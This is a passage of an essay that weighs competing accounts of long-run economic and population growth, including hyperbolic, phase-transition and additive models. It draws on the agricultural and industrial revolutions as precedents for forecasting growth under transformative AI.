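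He regressed population growth on population from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one observation at a time. *B* was significantly below 1, but it was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

If longer intervals get more weight, *B* becomes significantly above zero for most of the period, though still below 1. But this depends largely on one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, there is again no clear acceleration until around the industrial revolution. Kremer's series and HYDE differ widely over those 5,000 years, which makes the observation awkward to rely on.

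Garfinkel himself gives these regressions little weight, given the data. He puts somewhat more trust in archaeological studies that use radiocarbon dates to track regional populations. Many of their graphs show a population surge lasting a few thousand years, followed by a plateau or a decline. The researchers often link the surge to the start of intensive farming. During the surges, populations grew at about the rate usually estimated for 1 to 1500 CE. The pattern looks more like local jumps than a slow climb, but he was reading published graphs and did no statistical analysis.

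Christiano doubts that radiocarbon dates can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also suspects that researchers may use the surge that "intensive" farming is supposed to explain to decide when that farming began. Garfinkel didn't know whether they do, and thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

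His preferred alternative is a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell or a new feedback loop started over a few centuries, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one. He thinks most prominent economic historians hold some version of this view. It also helps explain why industrialisation began in Britain, even though China had about thirty times as many people.

South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and population size does not explain the difference. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, other barriers could once have held back every country. One possible barrier was energy, which premodern economies got almost entirely from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals.

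Garfinkel considers a phase transition at least about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth, but he doesn't claim to have shown that one happened. He thinks researchers know little about premodern growth rates.

### The replies

Roodman pointed out that any *B* above zero, including his own estimate of 0.55, leads to a singularity, so rejecting *B* = 1 does not settle the larger question of whether *B* is above zero. Garfinkel agreed that *B* > 0 is the more important claim.

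His regression provides little evidence for or against that claim, because his interval runs from a 13% fall in the growth rate with each doubling of population to a 41% rise. The result counts against Kremer's simplest model, but it is compatible both with no acceleration and with acceleration almost as strong as Roodman's.

Roodman also asked for an explicit account of the errors. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. When a model is wrong, its errors tend to run in one direction for long stretches, and researchers can test for that. This is a good standard, though the errors in Roodman's own preferred fit show this pattern.

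Roodman objects that separate growth modes lack a theory. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of every later revolution already existed 12,000 years ago but were too small to notice. Roodman knew of no simple equation in which the current state of the economy produces one jump after another. Garfinkel cites growth models that do produce a jump, such as one in which industry overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough. Such a model can explain one transition without giving a reason to expect another.

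Christiano accepted that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very poor, but he thought that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration and leaves people with their prior beliefs. He believed continuous acceleration was more likely because a model with three exponentials has many more adjustable parameters and should fit better even if it is wrong. He also suspected that people take separate revolutions seriously mainly because of historical folklore, which rests on the same guesswork as the figures.

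Garfinkel replied that the eras differ in what drove growth. Foragers who kept moving couldn't accumulate much capital. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep more draught animals, and industrial economies added organised research and fossil fuels. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless the causes all changed together. Garfinkel thinks they did, within a few centuries, and that some caused others, but he admits that the explanations are never entirely satisfying.

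Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about the period after 1500, which has better data. Christiano said that three exponentials fit these data terribly, since growth kept rising for centuries. Garfinkel saw no reason why a transition should follow the sum of two exponentials, especially while new methods were spreading unevenly between countries and crops from the Americas were feeding more people. That is reasonable, but it makes his account harder to refute, because a transition that may last several centuries and take any path will fit almost any rise in growth.

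Part of the disagreement is about how to count time. Christiano expects acceleration to arrive at random, with some chance of it in each doubling of output. By that measure, the first millennium CE, when world population did not double even once, matters very little compared with the twentieth century, when output doubled more than four times. The early data are therefore less of a problem for his view, but the lack of acceleration in recent decades is a bigger one, and he accepts that it makes continued stagnation more likely.

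In the discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes suggested that smooth growth and jumps can be the same process viewed over different timescales. Each improvement raises output until its gains run out, as happened with tractors once every farm that could use one had one. Total output looks exponential when many improvements arrive close together, but the economy seems to stagnate between them when they arrive far apart.

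### A change of pace around 1700

Newer population estimates give some support to both sides. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023, using HYDE for the years before 1800. His equation is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{T}\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_B}\right)$$

where *N* is population. The growth rate has a constant part, 1/*T*, and a part that rises with population. While *N* is far below *N*<sub>*B*</sub>, the constant part dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once *N* is well above it, growth is nearly hyperbolic.

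The equation fits the data up to 1700 with *T* at 2,800 years and *N*<sub>*B*</sub> at 390 million people. Population doubles about every 1,900 years at first, and growth gradually speeds up from about 3000 BCE. After 1700, the equation fits only with new constants.

| Curve | Fits the data for | World population in 2023 if it had continued | Date of infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10,000–3000 BCE | 0.2 billion | never |
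| Slowly accelerating | 10,000 BCE–1700 CE | 0.8 billion | 3130 |
| Nearly hyperbolic | 1700–2000 | about 37 billion | 2030 |

A single accelerating process can account for the early exponential growth, since one equation covers everything up to 1700, but it has trouble explaining the switch to a second curve, which Yakovenko dates to 1693. At the population of that time, about 580 million, the earlier curve implies growth of 0.09% a year and the later one 0.39%, so the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. If growth depended only on the size of the population, the same population could not have two growth rates. Von Foerster's hyperbola therefore describes about three centuries, and it is a mistake to extend it back through all of history.

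In the fits, growth accelerates both before and after the switch, so they don't support constant growth modes either. They suggest a feedback that was always present and became much stronger around 1700.

The sharpness of the change is less certain. HYDE's estimate for 1700 may be off by 25% either way, and Yakovenko does not test whether a single process with random shocks could have produced the same bend. He attributes the switch to fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But coal mattered little to world growth until the nineteenth century, according to Garfinkel, so it is an unlikely cause of a change in 1693. American crops and wider trade fit the timing better.

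Since 2000, world population has been below the hyperbola. Yakovenko borrows a formula from physics that replaces the singularity with a peak. His curve reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak about half a century later, in the mid-2080s. His formula makes the decline mirror the rise, so the steep fall is largely due to his choice of formula. The maximum already looks too low, since estimates for 2026 are about 8.3 billion. However, he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

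### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Both sides of the dispute assume that growth is at least exponential within each era. The economist Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it is slower than that. He studied total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage. Philippon finds that it grows by a constant amount:

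$$A_{t+1} = A_t + b \quad\text{instead of}\quad A_{t+1} = (1+g)\,A_t$$

With its 1947 level set at 1, American TFP has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45% growth at first but only about 0.9% by 2019, when TFP had reached about 2.8. On this account, economists should have expected the productivity slowdown that has puzzled them.

Philippon tested the additive and exponential rules by fitting both to data from 1947–1983 and forecasting 1984–2019. The additive forecast stayed close to the actual path, while the exponential forecast ended up far too high. Across 23 countries, the exponential rule's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive rule's.

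Income per person grows faster than TFP under this rule, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. The yearly gains in income therefore keep getting larger, even though the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

The amount added each year to productivity or income per person has occasionally jumped. Philippon finds a break around 1930 in American total factor productivity, after electricity had spread widely. For earlier periods he uses British income per person, which has breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. Growth looks linear between the breaks, and almost all of the long-run acceleration comes from the breaks.

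Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the idea more strictly in *Is Growth Additive?* (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who modelled research and population.) They let the trend drift over time in both models and began in 1890 with a 10% weight on additive growth. Each year they updated the weights according to how well each model had forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The weight on additive growth stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and was close to 100% by the end of the data in 2022. Additive growth also gave better forecasts in all but one of the 23 countries. The evidence was ambiguous for China, where stagnation ended around 1980.

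Jones and colleagues did not test hyperbolic growth. But a hyperbola curves upwards even more steeply than an exponential, so their result counts against the view that productivity at the frontier has been accelerating since the war. It is much weaker evidence about the distant past, when growth in world output was mostly growth in population.

In theory, additive growth means that new ideas add to old ones without multiplying them. In the equation for invention that Kremer used, a fixed number of researchers would produce constant additions if *φ* were zero. But the number of researchers has risen enormously, so the additions should have grown. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth does not solve this puzzle.

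### Why the figures separate the models so poorly

Even with the best modern data, it took decades before the evidence favoured one model. Jones and colleagues show that no one could have distinguished additive from exponential growth using the 1909 to 1949 figures in Solow's classic study of productivity, because a straight line with a kink around 1930 looked like a curve.

They also give a rough formula for how long such a test takes. When growth is 2% a year and the measurement error is 1%, the two forecasts differ clearly after about ten years. With growth of 0.05% a year and errors of 25%, which are more typical of premodern population, this takes about 1,700 years. Over such a long period, plagues, wars and changes in climate would have disturbed the trend.

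It is also hard to tell exponential from hyperbolic growth before 1700. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 610 million in 1700, which implies that growth sped up after 1 CE. But if the population in 1 CE was 294 million, growth was the same before and after, at about 0.043% a year. A population of 294 million is well within both HYDE's range and the spread of published estimates. Constant growth would also require about 34 million people in 5000 BCE, which is within HYDE's range but close to the top. Steady growth for nearly 12,000 years is not the most natural reading of the estimates, but it is consistent with them.

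More archaeological data could narrow these ranges but would help less with the other difficulty, which is that each account is hard to disprove because it allows so many outcomes. Random shocks in Roodman's model can move take-off by thousands of years, and a phase transition can have almost any shape.

### What each account implies for AI

Karnofsky's case for taking transformative AI seriously holds under either reading of history, since constant growth isn't the long-run rule in either. Christiano reached a similar view in the exchange with Garfinkel. He took the historical record to support a "maybe, maybe not", which is still a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

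This answers people who rule out another acceleration. The choice between the accounts still matters, because they differ on what to expect if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and on how much an argument for transformative AI has to establish.

If history is one accelerating process, AI would resume an old trend. Supporters of this view can plausibly attribute the end of acceleration to the demographic transition, but they still need to explain how AI would remove that obstacle. If they can, the trend gives a rough idea of what would follow. But the longer growth stays below Roodman's curve, the less anyone should rely on the curve to predict a date.

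If history moves in jumps, the historical record doesn't show when the next one will come or what will cause it. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps make at least one more jump more likely than not, but his estimate covers the whole future and isn't specific to AI. The case for AI has to come from evidence that it can remove whatever now limits growth. This account doesn't guarantee a gentler future, either. Roodman noted that if Hanson's pattern continued, the revolution after the next could follow within days.

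Christiano thinks a jump in growth caused by AI would probably build up more gradually. If an automated part of the economy doubled every one or two years, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth once it made up 10% of the total, and 10 points one or two years after that.

Additive growth gives the lowest forecast. With population held constant, Philippon projects that American output in 2060 will be 1.59 times its 2020 level, compared with 2 times under exponential growth. AI could beat this forecast by raising the yearly addition to productivity, as electricity apparently did. The estimates by Jones and colleagues imply that the yearly addition became about three and a half times as large between the early twentieth century and 1950. A similar increase today would raise American productivity growth from about 0.9% a year to about 3%, after which the percentage would start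 to fall again. That would be a major economic event, but far short of explosive growth.

For growth to become explosive, AI would have to change how productivity grows, so that each improvement makes the next one larger. Philippon finds it hard to think of examples of this outside computer manufacturing, and considers exponential productivity growth in services all but impossible "short of a true AI revolution". His data do not show how likely such a revolution is. Neither of the models he and his co-authors compared predicted the break of the 1930s, and a model that forecasts well between breaks would not predict the next one.

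## The agricultural revolution as a precedent

The adoption of farming is the first large change of pace to explain, whether history is a single acceleration or a few jumps. Population totals for the period are too rough to show how this change happened, but archaeologists have better evidence from charred seeds, graves and radiocarbon dates.

### Where farming began, and how slowly

People domesticated plants or animals independently in at least 11 regions, according to *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014). They began mostly in two periods, roughly 10,000–7000 BCE and 5000–2000 BCE. The count is uncertain because it is hard to tell whether a region started independently or got the idea from its neighbours. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), by the economist Andrea Matranga, uses a stricter list of seven: the Fertile Crescent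 in the Middle East, north China, south China, sub-Saharan Africa, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America.

A domesticated species has adapted to life under human management. In cereals, the main sign is that ripe ears keep their grain, whereas wild wheat and barley shed theirs. People harvesting with sickles collected more grain from the few plants that did not shed it. When they sowed part of the harvest, those plants became more common, whether or not anyone intended this. Larson and colleagues estimate that this change took about 2,000 to 4,000 years in wheat, barley and rice, though other researchers had suggested 100 to 200. Some crops may have changed faster. One American squash had lost its bitterness within 800 years of the first evidence of its domestication, perhaps because growers could taste the difference and save seeds from the less bitter fruit.

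Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, compared remains from two settlements 25 kilometres apart in southern Jordan:

| Settlement | Approximate date | Barley and emmer wheat | Average barley grain (breadth × thickness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharara | 9250–9200 BCE | Wild | 1.91 × 1.25 mm |
| El-Hemmeh, early | 9400–8700 BCE | Wild | 2.40 × 1.64 mm |
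| El-Hemmeh, late | 7500–7000 BCE | Domesticated | 2.47 × 1.77 mm |

The wild barley grains at early el-Hemmeh were nearly as large as the later domesticated ones. Carbon isotopes suggest that larger grains had received more water, but water availability explains only about a quarter of the variation in size there.

*When half is more than the whole* disputes the slow chronology of domestication. It questions how archaeologists interpret mixed remains of shedding and non-shedding cereals, and treats larger seeds as a later improvement to already domesticated crops. The Jordanian evidence supports the view that seed size is a poor sign of domestication. But it can't show how fast domestication happened, because the samples leave a gap of 1,200 years in which the change could have been quick or gradual. The slow chronology depends on comparing many sites across the Fertile Crescent, where non-shedding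 cereals became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE.

Farming also spread slowly. By Matranga's figures, it advanced from the Middle East into Europe at about a kilometre a year, or 25 kilometres in a generation. The first farmers appeared about 11,500 years ago, but the average place warm and wet enough for farming had none until 4,700 years ago.

### More births, then more deaths

The most direct evidence that farming raised birth rates comes from cemeteries. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* describes the demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's index, which divides the number of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 by the number who died at 5 or older. A growing population has more children relative to adults, so a larger share of its dead are young. The index leaves out children under five because their skeletons are often missing.

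In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014), Downey, Bocaege and colleagues calculated this index for 101 European cemeteries and dated each relative to the local arrival of farming. The median rose from 0.16 among foragers to 0.27 among farmers (*p* = 0.006), and the pattern suggests that population grew for about 720 years after farming arrived. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), Bocquet-Appel estimated that women had two more children on average than before. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports his estimate for the Levant as a rise from 4.5 children to 10.

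Researchers call this the Neolithic demographic transition. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* sets out a theory in which settled life and starchy food first allowed women to have more children, and population grew by 1–2% a year. Deaths, especially among infants, then rose to match births as disease spread and diets became less varied. Growth that fast must have been brief, because even 1% a year would multiply a population about 1,300-fold in 720 years.

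Downey and colleagues also used 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 European regions to estimate population, reasoning that more people leave more datable material. The number of dates from farming sites rose steeply, then generally fell within centuries. Dates from forager sites declined after farming arrived.

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly doubt that farming raised long-run population growth at all. From 7,900 radiocarbon dates, they estimate that the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year between about 11,000 and 4000 BCE. European societies that were farming or adopting farming grew at about the same rate. Zahid and colleagues suggest that global climate or human biology determined the growth rate. In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*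 (2016), the anthropologist Robert Bettinger considers their analysis reliable.

The result is compatible with the cemetery evidence if deaths rose almost as much as births. The two increases would have had to match very closely, because in Zahid and colleagues' calculation, 4.11 births per woman sustain growth of 0.04% a year and 4.15 would double that rate.

But forager populations could not have kept growing at this rate indefinitely. By Kremer's figures, Australia had about 0.026 foragers per square kilometre around 1500. At that density, all the land in his comparison of regions would hold between 3 and 4 million people, and at ten times that density, fewer than 40 million. By 1700 the world had some 600 million. Farming may not have raised growth much at first in every region, but the population could not have reached that size without it.

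### Smaller bodies

Studies that Matranga cites found that the first farmers were shorter than foragers and had more joint disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later research has mostly confirmed the loss of height, though in a few places height stayed the same or rose slightly. The review attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and more infection in permanent settlements. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast Europe. They found that growth suffered after the transition and took about 6,000 years to recover.

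Part of the decline in height may have been genetic. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict height, and found that Europe's foragers were genetically tall and that predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Since farmers migrated into Europe, comparing skeletons from before and after their arrival partly means comparing different populations.

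Smaller bodies may also reflect higher fertility. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that smaller body size coincided with population growth in the central Mediterranean, and suggested that reproduction and resistance to disease used energy that would otherwise have gone into bodily growth. If so, judging by height alone overstates how much less early farmers ate, but height still provides no evidence that ordinary people became better off.

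### Why people started farming

In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) attribute the timing of the agricultural revolution to climate. They think farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate was dry and swung sharply over short periods, and the air contained little carbon dioxide. They argue that farming became compulsory in the long run once the climate was warmer and steadier. Matranga objects that places near the equator had suitable climates for tens of thousands of years without anyone starting to farm there.

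Another explanation is population pressure, meaning that people turned to farming because they had outgrown their supply of wild food. Downey and colleagues consider this refuted, since European cemeteries show no population growth among foragers before farming arrived. But farming reached Europe from outside, so European cemeteries can't show why people elsewhere invented it.

Eastern North America is a better test because people did domesticate plants independently there. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that the region's population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing quickly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before domestication. People were not necessarily going hungry. Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* describes a modelling study in which improving conditions favoured denser populations in every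 known centre of domestication at the time domestication arose. If density was the deciding factor, farming became likely wherever the environment could support enough people.

Matranga's own explanation is that seasons became more extreme. By about 12,000 years ago, changes in the Earth's orbit had made sunlight in the northern hemisphere vary more over the year than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. A simple version of his model shows why this might lead people to settle. Suppose a hill yields 1.6 units of food in July and 0.4 in December, while a nearby valley yields nothing in July and 0.6 in December. A band that moves between them eats 1.6 units in July and 0.6 in December, because it can't carry stores. A band that stays on the hill and stores food eats 1 unit in each month.

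Matranga assumes that people value food by its logarithm, so a lean month hurts more than a plentiful one helps. The band therefore chooses the option with the larger product of the two months' food. Moving gives 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 and settling gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the band settles even though it has 9% less to eat. It can then easily start planting seeds because it lives beside a store of them.

In Matranga's preferred regression, an extra 8°C between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier. When he compares only places in the same neighbourhood, the association is with rainfall instead of temperature. The archaeological record matches 22 of his 28 predictions about the sequence of events in the seven places where farming originated. In Mexico and Central America, people took up some farming before they settled or stored food, the reverse of the order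 he predicted. His theory implies that farming is almost inevitable somewhere once seasons are extreme enough, but that other regions have to wait for neighbours to bring it.

The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi emphasise the role of property in the origin of farming. Foragers usually shared food, so anyone who planted a crop would have had to share the harvest with people who had done none of the work. Private claims would have solved this, but foragers had little reason to develop them because wild food was too scattered to be worth guarding. In their model, farming and property therefore had to emerge together, which was unlikely in any one place even after the climate improved.

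### What the separate origins mean for counting transitions

People had lived in both Africa and Asia for at least 60,000 years, and four of Matranga's seven origins of farming are there. If farming had been equally likely to begin in each place at any time in that period, the chance of all four starting in the last 12,000 years would be 1 in 625. A common cause is much more plausible, and the end of the ice age or the change in seasons is the obvious candidate. A slow build-up of knowledge could also have raised the odds everywhere, but only if it did so at about the same time in populations with little or no contact.

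This is a problem for estimates that treat great transitions as chance events with a constant probability, such as the estimate of about 2% per century. The chance that someone would take up farming seems to have been close to zero for most of the human past, then high for several thousand years, so an average over both periods is too high for the first and too low for the second. And if one change in conditions made all 11 origins of farming possible, they don't count as 11 independent transitions.

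A forecast therefore needs to identify what is holding the next transition back. The length of time since the last one is weak evidence about this. Even identifying the constraint may not be enough to predict when the transition will happen, since some regions began farming more than 5,000 years after the climate improved.

### Whether it was a revolution

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe popularised the term "Neolithic Revolution" in the 1930s. The political scientist James Scott objects in *Against the Grain* (2017) that people in Mesopotamia settled and grew crops thousands of years before the first states, while continuing to hunt, fish and gather. *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, also describes people who farmed a little or stopped farming. People in Britain adopted cereals from the Continent, then largely abandoned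 them for hazelnuts around 3300 BCE, though they still kept cattle and pigs. Larson and colleagues agree that domestication did not always proceed in one direction.

Scott also argues that early farming caused no population explosion, because on his figures the world total barely rose between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. His total for 5000 BCE is the one Kremer used, about a quarter of HYDE's estimate. Even on Scott's figures, population grew over those five millennia at a rate that would double it about every 15,500 years. This was far faster than growth among early foragers, and growth sped up again over the next five millennia.

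The change also remains after allowing for the large errors in the data. HYDE's ranges allow at most 8.9 million people in 10,000 BCE and at least 58 million in 1 CE. Even with those figures, population doubled about every 3,700 years. Growth over millennia did change enormously, though the critics are right that few people experienced a revolution.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

The wild plants and animals of a region limited how many foragers could live there. Farmers raised that limit and could keep raising it. This is good evidence that a change in how people obtain food and energy can raise population growth for thousands of years. Farming also made states possible, because rulers could store grain and, as Scott emphasises, measure and tax it. AI could have a comparable effect if it removed a similarly basic limit.

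Farming took about 2,400 years to take over from hunting in Hanson's model, and archaeologists find a change at least as slow, so the precedent does not support a fast transition. But farming was slow partly because plants had to evolve and farmers had to travel on foot, so it is not good evidence that an AI transition would be slow either.

The shift to farming also gives no reason to expect higher living standards for the people who live through a transition. The gains from AI could be more lasting because rich countries today, unlike early farming economies, are not Malthusian, but that argument is based on modern economies rather than the agricultural precedent.

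The first farmers also could not have known what they were starting. Domestication took 2,000 to 4,000 years, or roughly 80 to 160 generations, and much of the selection was unintentional. If Matranga is right, people settled and stored food to get through the lean season, without intending to create the crowded, taxed societies in which their distant descendants would live.

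## The industrial revolution as a precedent

The industrial revolution began in Britain, reached much of the world within two centuries and eventually raised ordinary people's incomes above those of any earlier society. Early farming, by contrast, took millennia to spread and left most people no better fed. Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain from about 1760 to 1830, the decades of the spinning jenny, Arkwright's water frame and Watt's steam engine, yet the British economy grew slowly in those years.

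### British growth before and after the revisions

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published pioneering national accounts for the period in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962), and found that growth quickened in the 1740s and again, more sharply, in the 1780s and 1790s. A review essay of the same title by the economic historian Knick Harley explains that they had little direct evidence for the eighteenth century. They used population to estimate most of the output of farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index, and foreign trade to estimate much of manufacturing. Their index speeds up in the 1740s because population did, and in the 1780s because trade did. By their own figures for separate industries, textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of manufacturing more than doubled.

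Harley and Nicholas Crafts rebuilt the estimates in the 1980s and early 1990s. For the early nineteenth century, the main problem was that Deane and Cole had corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.3% a year from 1801 to 1830 in accounts that relied on Deane and Cole, and by 0.19% a year in the current accounts. Historians have since learned that industry was already larger in the mid-eighteenth century than Crafts and Harley had assumed, which implies faster productivity growth within industry. Crafts found that most of the revised account still held.

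The famous machines of the industrial revolution changed only a small part of Britain's economy at first, and steam added little to national growth before 1830. Growth in total factor productivity then rose to between 0.6% and 0.8% a year from 1830 to 1860. It peaked at 2.44% a year from 1950 to 1973, almost two centuries after Watt patented his steam engine.

### When sustained growth began

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the start of productivity growth in English wages and population back to 1250. Their simplest equation is

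$$w = \phi + a - \alpha l$$

where *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *a* of productivity and *l* of the number of workers, and *φ* is a constant. The exponent *α* describes how much wages fall when more people work the same land. If *α* is one-half, for example, doubling the number of workers lowers wages by 29%. If the number of workers doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 41%.

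Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved England's population and real wages rose. By 1630, both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. Productivity had apparently not grown in the meantime, since growth would have raised wages for the same number of workers. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate that productivity was flat until 1600, grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 (about half in total), and grew by about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

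The date when English productivity began to grow is more certain than the rate at which it grew. The first version of Bouscasse and colleagues' paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth after 1600 at 4% a decade. The 2023 version lowered this to 3%, and the version published in 2025 lowered it to 2%. All three versions date the start of growth to 1600, as do calculations that use other wage series or account for changes in the number of days people worked. In a rival series by Gregory Clark, however, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the gap to an error that Clark later corrected, but their method assumes that employers paid workers the full value of what each added to output, which is a strong assumption for medieval England.

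The estimated size of the later acceleration depends partly on how the model treats land. Coal-fired steam power let people produce energy without using much land, so land became much less of a constraint on growth. Bouscasse et al. estimate that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 and by 0.29% in 1860. If they hold land's importance constant, estimated productivity growth after 1800 is 16% a decade instead of 5%. They regard the choice as a matter of how detailed a model one wants.

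### Six measures of wellbeing and power

Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, set out the figures behind the six measures that he used to explain how large a "transformative" change would be. They cover the years from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE:

| What he wanted to track | Measure | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | Peak about 36 years higher by 2000 |
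| Income | World output per person | $90 to $200 | $679 in 1900, $6,539 in 2000 |
| Poverty | Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | Fell steeply |
| Energy | Calories captured per person per day | Very slow rise | Rose steeply |
| Technology | War-making capacity | Tiny by modern standards | Rose enormously |
| Political freedom | Share of people in democracies | Under 1% | Rose steeply |

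Muehlhauser chose military power as a measure of wellbeing because a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly people and goods, and because historians have recorded wars unusually well. The energy and military figures cover only the most developed regions of East and West.

The table is better evidence for the size of the rise than for the stability before it. Muehlhauser had no continuous early data for life expectancy or poverty, so he drew slowly changing lines to represent what historians generally believe. His source on democracy starts in 1800, and he entered zero for every earlier year. His income figures come from De Long's series with the fourfold adjustment for new goods. Even without that adjustment, income per person rose far more after 1800 than it had varied before.

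*Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2022) disputes Steven Pinker and Hans Rosling's claim that nearly everyone was extremely poor before industrialization. It links the spread of capitalism from the sixteenth century to falling wages, shorter stature and earlier deaths, and dates significant improvement only to around the twentieth century. If that is right, Muehlhauser's baseline is too low for some regions and the gains came later than his charts suggest. The gains would still be real, since every country today has a life expectancy at least as high as the highest of any country in 1800.

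Muehlhauser found no long-run figures for happiness, social ties or the share of people in slavery. He also assumed the industrial revolution caused the improvements and called that assumption "quite plausibly wrong". Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, guesses that life is now better than it has ever been, but thinks very little is known about quality of life in earlier periods.

### Accident or accumulation

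Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world, and no industrial revolution followed. Muehlhauser infers that industrialisation needed several conditions at once. Historians disagree about what those conditions were and how likely they were to coincide, which affects whether to expect a similar event.

Robert Allen argues that the industrial revolution began in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour by burning fuel. He estimated that a spinning jenny returned about 38% a year on the investment in England and 2.5% in France, but lost money in India. Early steam engines used so much coal that few were worth running except at mines, but engineers kept improving them until they were profitable almost anywhere. Jason Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, finds Allen's argument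 for cheap coal among the most convincing, though he thinks a focus on coal and steam misses a longer and broader trend.

The evidence on wages has weakened Allen's case. Judy Stephenson found that London building workers took home 20–30% less than the rates he had used, because contractors kept the difference. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda compared English counties and found that the textile industry grew most where wages were low and mechanical skills were high, and that being near coal made no difference. Allen compares countries, so the county comparison doesn't refute him outright, but his mechanism should also work between counties. If he is right, the industrial revolution began almost by accident, since few places combined high wages with cheap coal. Later labour-saving inventions would be less surprising, because high wages are now common.

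Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, explains the industrial revolution mainly by knowledge and culture. Craftsmen had often known that a technique worked without knowing why, so their improvements stalled. From the seventeenth century, European scholars and craftsmen increasingly shared what they knew, and thinkers who offended one ruler could move to another's territory. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer found some support for this in France. Towns with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment reference work, grew faster once industrialisation began, but not before. Mokyr's account fits the early textile machines less well, because their inventors used very little science. He doesn't consider Europe's culture of inquiry inevitable. But organised science has outlasted the conditions that produced it, so his account gives more reason than Allen's to expect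 further large changes.

Kenneth Pomeranz argues that luck was decisive. In his view, people in China's Yangtze delta lived about as well as the English until the late eighteenth century, and both regions were running short of land. England escaped this shortage because it had conveniently placed coal and could import crops from the Americas, many of them grown by enslaved people. By his estimate, replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. Allen and several co-authors later found that Chinese city workers already earned much less than workers in London and Amsterdam.

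The English productivity series shows land becoming less important in production, as Pomeranz would expect. But productivity began to grow in 1600, before England had a lasting colony in America. Coal and colonies may therefore explain how growth escaped the limits of land, but not how it began. If the escape depended on them, the industrial revolution gives little reason to expect a similar escape in the future.

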